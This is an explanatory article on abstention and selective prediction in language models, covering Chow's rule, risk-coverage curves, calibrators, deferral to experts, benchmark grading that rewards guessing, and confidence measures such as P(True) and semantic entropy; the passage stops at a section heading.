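# Abstention and selective prediction in language models using a second model to estimate uncertainty

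## What is abstention, and what does a second model add?

A language model usually answers a question whether or not it has the information it needs. Abstention means withholding an answer because it is likely to be wrong. The system might return "I don't know", ask for a missing detail or pass the question to a person. Selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies this choice, was already about sixty years old in 2017, according to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Some systems leave the choice to a second model, or to a small module attached to the first, whose only function is to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong.

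### Why fluent text can be wrong

The generator, the model that writes the answer, produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and the answer so far, called the prefix, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one and adds it to the prefix. The generator uses no outside source during this process unless someone has connected a search tool or supplied a document.

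Before choosing each token, the generator passes the text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In the model used in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. Because a hidden state carries information about the text up to that point, researchers look there for early signs of an error. They often use a probe, which is a small classifier they train on hidden states.

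Generators become fluent by training to predict the next token in very large collections of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show why a model trained this way writes grammatically but gets birthdays wrong. Grammatical patterns recur throughout the training text, while a stranger's date of birth follows no pattern and may occur once or not at all. For a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. When they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion.

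Later stages of training reduce such errors, but the way developers score models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a question about someone's birthday, where guessing a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and abstaining has none.

The wording of an answer doesn't reliably show when it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

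### Two meanings of "grounded"

Hallucination is fluent output that is not grounded. "Grounded" can mean either faithful to a supplied source or true of the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how researchers first defined hallucination relative to a source, then widened the term to include factual errors in general.

The two meanings often agree. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine is false and contradicts the article. If the summary adds that Merck makes the vaccine, that detail is true but unsupported, because the article never mentions it. If the article contained a mistake and the summary repeated it, the summary would be faithful to the article but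 false.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give separate rules for judging faithfulness and factual correctness. Both rules start by splitting an answer into claims. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains even one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. They compared automatic labelling methods with human judgements of factual correctness on 900 answers, and the methods closest to strict faithfulness erred mostly by labelling correct answers as hallucinations. The choice of rule matters when training an estimator, because the estimator will learn whichever definition its labels follow. A tool that summarises contracts needs faithfulness labels, while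 one that answers trivia questions without a source needs factual labels.

### Abstaining and refusing

A model may also decline a request because the answer would be harmful. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call this safety refusal and note that it occurs even when the model is capable of complying. Abstention, by contrast, means declining when there is too little basis for a reliable answer, because the evidence is missing, the question rests on a false premise, or the model lacks the knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts both behaviours as abstention. The narrower sense, which excludes safety refusal, is the useful one for an estimator of error, because correct instructions for making a poison should get a low error score even though the model should not provide them.

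### A function that answers and a function that releases

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a selective predictor as a pair of functions, (f, g). Given a question x, f produces an answer, f(x), and g outputs 1 or 0. The system releases f(x) if g(x) = 1 and returns "don't know" if g(x) = 0. They worked with image classifiers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to language models.

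Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers:

selective risk = wrong answers released ÷ all answers released

Neither number means much alone. A system can reach a selective risk of zero by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

In practice, g usually compares a risk score r(x) with a threshold τ. An estimator gives each answer its score, and the system releases the answer if r(x) is at most τ. The developer chooses τ using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held back for this purpose. For example, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets τ to the largest value at which the observed error rate among answered examples stays within a target. The right target depends on how bad a wrong answer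 is compared with no answer.

In an invented example, the generator answers ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly. The estimator then estimates the probability that each answer is wrong.

| Answer | Estimated probability of error | Actual result | Threshold 0.13 | Threshold 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | right | release | release |
| B | 0.03 | right | release | release |
| C | 0.05 | right | release | release |
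| D | 0.06 | right | release | release |
| E | 0.08 | wrong | release | withhold |
| F | 0.10 | right | release | withhold |
| G | 0.12 | right | release | withhold |
| H | 0.15 | wrong | withhold | withhold |
| I | 0.20 | wrong | withhold | withhold |
| J | 0.30 | wrong | withhold | withhold |

Without a threshold, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 40%. At a threshold of 0.13, the system releases seven answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is one in seven, about 14%. At 0.07, it releases four answers, all correct. Selective risk falls to zero, but coverage drops to 40% because the system also withholds F and G, which were correct. The estimator's false alarm rate, the share of correct answers it flags, is two out of six at this threshold.

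Moving the threshold across its full range traces a curve of selective risk against coverage. The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes the trade-off in one number, and lower is better. Releasing the ten answers one at a time, lowest score first, and averaging the selective risk after each step gives an AURC of about 0.15. Random ordering would give 0.40 on average. Even a perfect ordering would give 0.11, because the four wrong answers are eventually released too.

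### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC measures only ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The score orders 22 of them correctly, all except E against F and E against G, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Real results are usually lower. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, and the hedging words that Sadi and colleagues coded reached only 0.56.

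Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an estimator is calibrated, about 20% of the answers to which it gives a 20% chance of error turn out wrong. The invented estimator ranks answers well but is far too optimistic. Its ten error probabilities average 0.11, which amounts to a forecast of roughly one error, but there were four.

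An estimator can also be well calibrated but unable to rank answers. Suppose it gave all ten answers the same probability, 0.40. Its forecast would match the error rate exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would release every answer or withhold every answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a pair of similar toy cases to show that neither property implies the other. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that an estimator is useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that expected calibration error, a common measure, can approach zero for a model that always predicts the average.

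The score used to choose which answers to release has to rank cases coherently but need not be a true probability, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out. If every score in the table and every threshold were tripled, the system would release the same answers. Calibration becomes important when a person reads the score as a probability, or when a developer sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of abstaining, instead of fitting it to labelled examples.

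### The design in four parts

A system with a separate estimator has four parts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which all four are easy to see.

- Generator: the language model that writes the answer. One of theirs was Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta.
- Estimator: the model or module that scores the risk of error. Theirs is a probe that reads the hidden state of each token and outputs the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar item. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.
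- Decision rule: whatever turns scores into an alarm. Theirs raises one when any single token scores above a threshold.
- Action: what follows the alarm. Their system stops writing and returns "I don't know"; other systems search for evidence or call in a person.

A developer can change one part without changing the others. For example, a hospital and a quiz site could use the same generator and estimator with different thresholds. Separating the parts also makes experiments easier to interpret, because a disappointing result may come from a poor estimator, a badly chosen threshold or an unhelpful action.

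### Before, during or after the answer

The estimator can act at three stages, which roughly match Wen and colleagues' grouping of methods into those that work on the input, during processing or on the output.

Abstaining before the model answers saves the computation needed to generate the answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token predicts, before the generator writes anything, whether its first attempt at a program will pass the tests. Part of such a signal may be superficial, because prompt length alone predicts success better than chance. The experiment therefore includes a version that removes the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

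An early estimator has no access to the answer, which can limit how well it works. In *HARISSA* (2026), a system of self-checks for models that run on local devices, a classifier given only the text of the question reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but 0.53, close to guessing, on medical exam questions. The text of a puzzle tends to show that it is hard, but the text of a medical question doesn't show whether the model has the fact needed to answer it. The generator's hidden state adds some information about that, and its state after the answer also reflects what it wrote. HARISSA's policy is therefore to have the model write every direct answer and to base the decision on a check of the finished answer.

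An estimator that runs while the model is writing its answer falls between these. It can catch an invented name as it appears, before a reader relies on it, but it has to score an unfinished answer.

### Why separate the judge from the writer?

The simplest alternative to a second model is to ask the generator how sure it is, but this can work poorly. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the model's score for its own answers had an AUROC of 0.57, while a trained confidence module reached 0.88 on the same task. Part of the advantage surely comes from the module's training on examples of right and wrong answers, which the self-score did not have.

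Two studies remove the main objection to an outside judge, which is that a trained generator should be the best judge of its own work. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that on full test sets, probes on other models' hidden states did about as well as probes on the generator's own in mathematics, and in two of three models on factual questions. These averages may still hide a signal available only to the generator. When two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, a probe on either will pick up which questions are hard, which makes such a signal difficult to detect.

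A second model is also practical because developers can train it only to estimate whether an answer is right, while the generator has to be fluent, helpful and often willing to guess. If the estimator is a simple probe, adding it doesn't change the generator's weights or its ordinary output. But the estimator can make mistakes too. In long answers, the best probes that Obeso and colleagues trained caught only about 70% of invented items when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones.

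## When is it better to refuse than to answer?

Abstaining makes sense when an answer is so likely to be wrong that giving it would do more harm than withholding it. C. K. Chow formalized this as a rule in 1970. Later researchers kept the rule but changed how a system estimates its chance of being right and what happens when it declines.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

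p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Abstaining costs c whatever the answer would have been. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as

p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected loss of 0.1, which is lower than the 0.2 for abstaining, while an answer with a 70% chance has a higher expected loss of 0.3. At exactly 80%, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss.

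The value of c depends on the application, not the model. If a wrong answer costs a shop £50 in refunds and passing the question to staff costs £10, then c is 10/50, or 0.2. Many later papers state the required probability directly and call it t, so t = 1 − c.

The rule minimizes expected loss if p is the true probability, but a system only has an estimate. Consider the ten invented answers in the previous section. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule releases every answer whose estimated probability of error is at most 0.20, so the system releases answers A to I and withholds one. Three of the nine released answers are wrong, so the total loss is 3.2. Declining all ten questions would have given a loss of only 2.0. The rule does worse here because the estimated probabilities of error are too low. With a threshold of 0.07 on the same scores, the system would have made no errors and abstained six times,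 for a loss of 1.2.

### Trading coverage for risk

Developers often can't quantify the harm of an abstention. They may instead ask how many questions the system can answer while keeping errors below some limit. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this trade-off in 2010 for problems without noise, where some rule in a known family labels every example correctly. A system can then avoid errors by answering only where every rule in the family that fits its training examples gives the same answer. The correct rule is one of them, so a unanimous answer must be right. This reduces coverage, because the system has to decline wherever those rules disagree.

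Language models offer no such certainty, so the trade-off becomes statistical. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, write selective risk in a more general form, with a loss L in place of a simple count of errors:

selective risk = E[L(f(X), Y) × g(X)] ÷ E[g(X)]

Here Y is the correct answer, E means the average over all inputs a system might receive, and E[g(X)] is the coverage. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though a developer could assign a larger loss to serious errors.

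For a given coverage, the best policy is to answer the questions with the highest true probability p of being right. Suppose a system answers a question with p = 0.6 and withholds an answer to one with p = 0.9. Answering the second instead of the first leaves coverage unchanged and reduces expected errors by 0.3. Repeating such swaps until none is left produces a threshold on p, which is Chow's rule again. Changing c moves the system along the curve of risk against coverage.

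*Interviewer-Candidate Role Play* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2021) compares systems by AURC, which averages the error rate over all thresholds, because the right threshold differs between uses such as film recommendations and medical diagnosis. That average can hide a difference at the threshold a developer will use. A more accurate generator also lowers the AURC even if the estimator ranks answers no better than before, so a fair comparison between estimators uses the same set of answers. A common alternative is to fix the accuracy, say at 80%, and report the highest coverage that achieves it.

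Geifman and El-Yaniv applied these ideas to deep networks in 2017. They used a trained network's own confidence as the score, without changing the network. They then chose the threshold on labelled examples so that selective risk would stay below a set limit with high probability. This guarantee relies on new inputs resembling those examples.

### Learning what to reject

A threshold on the predictor's confidence can work only as well as that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. To get around this limit, Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri proposed in 2016 learning a second function, the rejector, along with the predictor. The loss on each training example is 1 if the rejector accepts a wrong answer, c if it rejects the answer, and 0 if it accepts a right one. These values are the same as Chow's, but the rejector can use any feature of the input. Thresholding confidence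 is the special case in which the rejector uses only the predictor's own score. The loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between values, so training uses smoother functions that lie above it.

If the predictor's confidence ranks answers by their true probability of being correct, a rejector with the same inputs can't improve on a well-chosen threshold on that confidence. The rejector can do better when two groups of questions get the same confidence but have different error rates, and some other feature of the question or answer distinguishes the groups.

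Recalibration doesn't solve that problem if it keeps the scores in the same order. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, as improving calibration but leaving AUROC unchanged. Two answers with equal scores before such a correction still have equal scores afterwards.

### An early calibrator for question answering

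Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a separate estimator in a setting where confidence goes wrong in this way. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a supplied passage. All the training questions came from SQuAD, a standard collection based on Wikipedia. Half the test questions also came from SQuAD, and the other half came from a different collection, such as one about news articles or one of trivia with web snippets.

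The model answered about 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the five other collections. Declining every unfamiliar question would have lost many correct answers. The model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen phrase, was lower on unfamiliar questions but still too high. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere.

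Suppose there are 100 questions at that confidence, half from each source, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0.3 for an abstention. Answering all of them gives an expected loss of 37.5, while declining all of them gives 30. A rejector that could distinguish the sources would answer the 50 SQuAD questions and decline the rest, for an expected loss of 10 + 15 = 25. No confidence threshold can do this, because the two groups have the same score.

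The estimator, which Kamath and colleagues call a calibrator, was a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It predicted whether an answer was right from seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the answering model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the answering model hadn't seen and 1,600 questions from one other collection. The unfamiliar test questions came from a third collection, so the change of subject in testing was different from the one in training. They tested all 20 pairings of training and test collections, with 8,000 test questions in each.

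| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Plain confidence, with the practice collection added to the answering model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the practice collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

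At 80% accuracy, using the calibrator instead of the model's own confidence increased the share of questions answered by about eight percentage points. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) fell from 0.205 to 0.185, which is well above the 0.096 that a perfect ordering would achieve. The extra questions were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the answering model.

Most of the calibrator's information came from the model's own probabilities. Without those five features, coverage at 80% accuracy dropped to 24.6%. Removing passage length lowered coverage to 51.7%, probably in part because length differs so much between collections that it helps identify a question's source. Length might not be as useful on other material.

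The advantage nearly disappeared when the test questions came entirely from SQuAD or entirely from elsewhere, as the theory predicts. Training the calibrator on TriviaQA helped with SearchQA, which also uses web snippets, but no collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When samples from the test collection were available, adding them to the answering model's training data and using that model's plain confidence worked better than training a calibrator on them.

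Kamath and colleagues also measured the model's own confidence by running the model 30 times on each question, switching off a random part of the network each time, and averaging the probability of the answer. A threshold on this average reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the simple calibrator. A calibrator that also used the 30 runs reached 60.0%. The simple calibrator was therefore appealing partly because it needed only one run.

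### Selectors for newer language models

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, repeated the comparison with a current generator, Qwen3-14B, an openly available model that answers from memory. For the baseline, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the resulting probability on 500 labelled questions. For the alternative, they trained an adapted version of the same model, called a selector, on 8,000 question–answer pairs to predict whether an answer was right. They tested both methods on the same answers, at required confidences of 0.65 and 0.85.

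On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Much of the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, where the baseline released only two of 2,000 answers. At the 0.65 threshold, the two methods had similar coverage, but the error rate still fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

As a control, Terven and colleagues refit the baseline's score using the selector's 8,000 labels. The score did not improve, with coverage of 20.1% and an error rate of 23.0%. The extra labels couldn't help because refitting left the answers ranked in the same order. The selector had learned a better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.852 against the baseline's 0.779.

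With its better ranking, the selector beat the baseline on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine, but it still scored worse than a system that never answered. Its threshold relied on probabilities calibrated on TriviaQA, a different set of questions. The automatic grader probably scored both methods too low, since a review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong. The selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after those labels were corrected, but the corrections didn't establish that answering was worthwhile on NQ-Open.

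A second model can also serve as a rejector without being trained as one. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend an answer while another challenged its weakest points. They released the answer only if the challenger accepted it and the first model never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, the system released 77% of its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.2% of those were right. But a rejector needs to know enough about the subject to notice a mistake. With weaker pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, accepted answers were no more likely to be right than rejected ones, and sometimes less likely.

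Separating the rejector also lets a developer give it a different goal. Fisch and colleagues trained one to withhold predictions whose stated probabilities were unreliable, even when the predictions were probably right. Their main example is a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. Predicting "no cancer" would be right 70% of the time, but a doctor needs to know about the 30% risk. That estimate is worth releasing if it is accurate, but a rejector that aims only to reduce errors might withhold it because the outcome is uncertain.

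### Deferring to an expert

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. In practice, the appropriate penalty often depends on who or what answers instead. Research on learning to defer, including 2020 work by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, replaces the fixed penalty with one based on the expected performance of a particular expert, which may be a person or a stronger model.

Suppose the expert has probability q of answering this question correctly and consulting them costs d. The expected cost of deferring is (1 − q) + d, while the cost of answering is still 1 − p. The system should answer when

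p ≥ q − d

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and consulting an expert carries a penalty of 0.05. If the expert has a 95% chance of being right, the model should defer, because answering is justified only if its own chance is at least 90%. If the question is outside the expert's field and the expert's chance is 72%, that threshold falls to 67%, so the model should answer. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the model would abstain in both cases.

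The drawback is that the system now has to estimate two probabilities. It needs examples of the expert's answers to learn that expert's strengths, and a new expert may have different strengths. If the developer trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, the predictor can also specialise in questions the expert tends to get wrong. This isn't possible when the developer can't change the generator.

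### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A test's grading also sets a penalty for abstaining, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Under the usual right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" gets the same score as an error. In Chow's terms, c = 1, so the system should answer whenever p is at least 0, which is always. Kalai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models. At least one possible answer always has some chance of being right, so the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

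"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses out of ten, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate but made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

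The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then positive when

p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t

Adding p × t to both sides leaves p > t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper printed a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the later version.

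| Required confidence t | Penalty for an error | Equivalent c in Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. OpenAI argues for adding such penalties to the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other benchmarks rank models by accuracy.

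Kalai and colleagues tested whether the new scoring would change which systems look good. As a simple safeguard, they had four leading models of the time answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer choosing by score would therefore adopt the safeguard only under the scoring with the stated penalty.

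### Does stating the penalty change what models do?

The incentive argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that a model will follow a threshold in its instructions, and the same experiment gave reason to doubt that it will. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the safeguard, at penalties of 3 and 9, they scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers.

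Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point. The models' abstention depended on the wording of the instruction and hardly at all on the threshold.

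The models' lack of information about their own accuracy was only part of the explanation. Moon also gave each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it only had to compare two numbers, but its decisions still barely followed the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when given this probability, but their abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only about three points when the threshold increased from 0.5 to 0.9.

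These results don't refute the case for penalties, because that case is about what developers would build if benchmarks rewarded it, and no model in either experiment was developed under such scoring. Researchers disagree about whether one model can learn to follow every threshold. OpenAI suggests that a single model may be best at all thresholds if the question states which one applies. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which tries to train such a model, cites earlier work arguing that a single model lacks the capacity to do this.

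If the threshold is applied outside the generator, the generator doesn't have to follow an instruction about when to abstain. Moon had the models answer every question, estimated the probability that each answer was right, and released only answers whose estimate was above the threshold. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this method scored clearly higher than asking the model to abstain. But the estimates relied on labelled examples of the same kind of question. When Moon calibrated them on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by answering none.

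## How far can a model's own confidence be trusted?

A threshold applied outside the generator needs a confidence score, and the easiest scores to obtain come from the generator itself. Developers can read its token probabilities, ask it to judge its own answer, or have it answer several times and measure how much the answers disagree, all without training a second model. These scores are useful when the generator is guessing, but they can fail badly when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

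### Token probabilities

Token probabilities give a rough confidence score, and the generator already computes them. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of generating exactly that answer is their product, 0.36. Because products shrink as answers get longer, researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The average here is −0.34, and removing the minus sign gives a risk score of 0.34.

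Entropy is a related measure that takes in the alternatives as well as the chosen token. For a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability p, it is

H = −Σ p × ln p

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Both measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A generator asked for the capital of France might start its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It" (as in "It's Paris") with 0.3 and "France's" with 0.2. The entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, although all three openings lead to the same answer.

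How much this matters depends on the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* used the averaged logarithm to find wrong answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. It tested two small open models, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The AUROC was 0.783 for Ministral and 0.504 for Gemma, which is no better than guessing.

### Asking the model about its answer

A system can also give the generator's answer back to it and prompt it to label the answer true or false. The score, known as P(True), is the probability the generator assigns to the reply "true", regardless of which reply it then writes. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described it in 2022.

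Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a version of P(True) whose prompt includes up to 20 solved examples and lists ten other answers from the same generator beside the one being judged. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its average AUROC was 0.698, hardly above the 0.691 for entropy over token sequences. P(True) improved with model size, and the largest model in the average had 70 billion parameters, so current models may do better. Terven and colleagues' baseline, a true-or-false score from the newer Qwen3-14B, reached 0.779 on TriviaQA.

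Stated confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks the generator how confident it is, and the generator writes a number such as "90%". This works even when users can't see the model's token probabilities. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that, for chat models trained on human feedback, the stated number was usually better calibrated than those probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

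Ranking answers by confidence is harder, because models tend to state a narrow range of round numbers. Miao Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the values they collected lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. A threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when they share the same number. One would expect a result like the AUROC of 0.57 mentioned earlier when self-reported scores vary so little and correlate so weakly with errors.

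### Semantic entropy

A generator that is guessing should give different answers when asked the same question again. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though its instructions were identical. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. Semantic entropy detects them by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording.

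The method has four steps:

1. The generator answers the question once at a low temperature, a setting that makes it nearly always choose its most probable tokens. This is the answer the system may release.
2. It answers the same question ten more times at a normal temperature, so that less probable answers also turn up.
3. A language model sorts the ten samples by meaning. It compares each sample with one member of every existing group and adds it to a group if the two answers imply each other, given the question. If no group fits, the sample starts a new one.
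4. The system takes the share of samples in each group as that meaning's probability and computes the entropy of those shares.

In an invented example, someone asks when a town's bridge opened. The ten samples all use different words, but they contain only three dates.

| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It opened in 1937 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
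| It opened in 1913 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would have been 0 if all ten samples had given the same date, and 2.30 if they had given ten different ones. Counting each exact wording as a separate answer would also have produced 2.30, because no two samples were identical. The system compares 0.90 with its threshold and releases or withholds the answer from step 1. The score depends on the question as much as on the answer. The date 1931 may well be correct, but the samples suggest that the generator could easily have produced a different one.

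This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version, which weights each meaning by the probabilities the generator gave to the sampled wordings, performed about equally well. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, about 0.1 higher than token entropy or P(True). It also beat a classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on the generator's hidden states, which reached 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, so it doesn't depend on a training collection.

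The sorting step can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of the sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wants to know.

### What the extra samples cost

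The generator writes eleven answers instead of one. It can write them in parallel, so the user may not wait eleven times as long, but each answer still takes computation. Sorting takes more. If the three dates in the example first appear in the order of the table, step 3 takes 12 comparisons, each checked in both directions. Ten answers with ten different meanings would take 45. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, itself a large model, for this step, but a much smaller model trained to recognise implication can also do it.

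Longer texts require more sampling, because a paragraph can be right about one thing and wrong about another. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This required at least 450 extra answers, about 21 per biography. Semantic entropy found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy than semantic entropy only once the system had rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims.

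A probe can learn to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, whether the semantic entropy would be high. It takes less compute than sampling because it needs no samples once trained, but it is less accurate. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient*, the average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.826 with sampling and 0.745 with the probe.

### Why a consistent error looks safe

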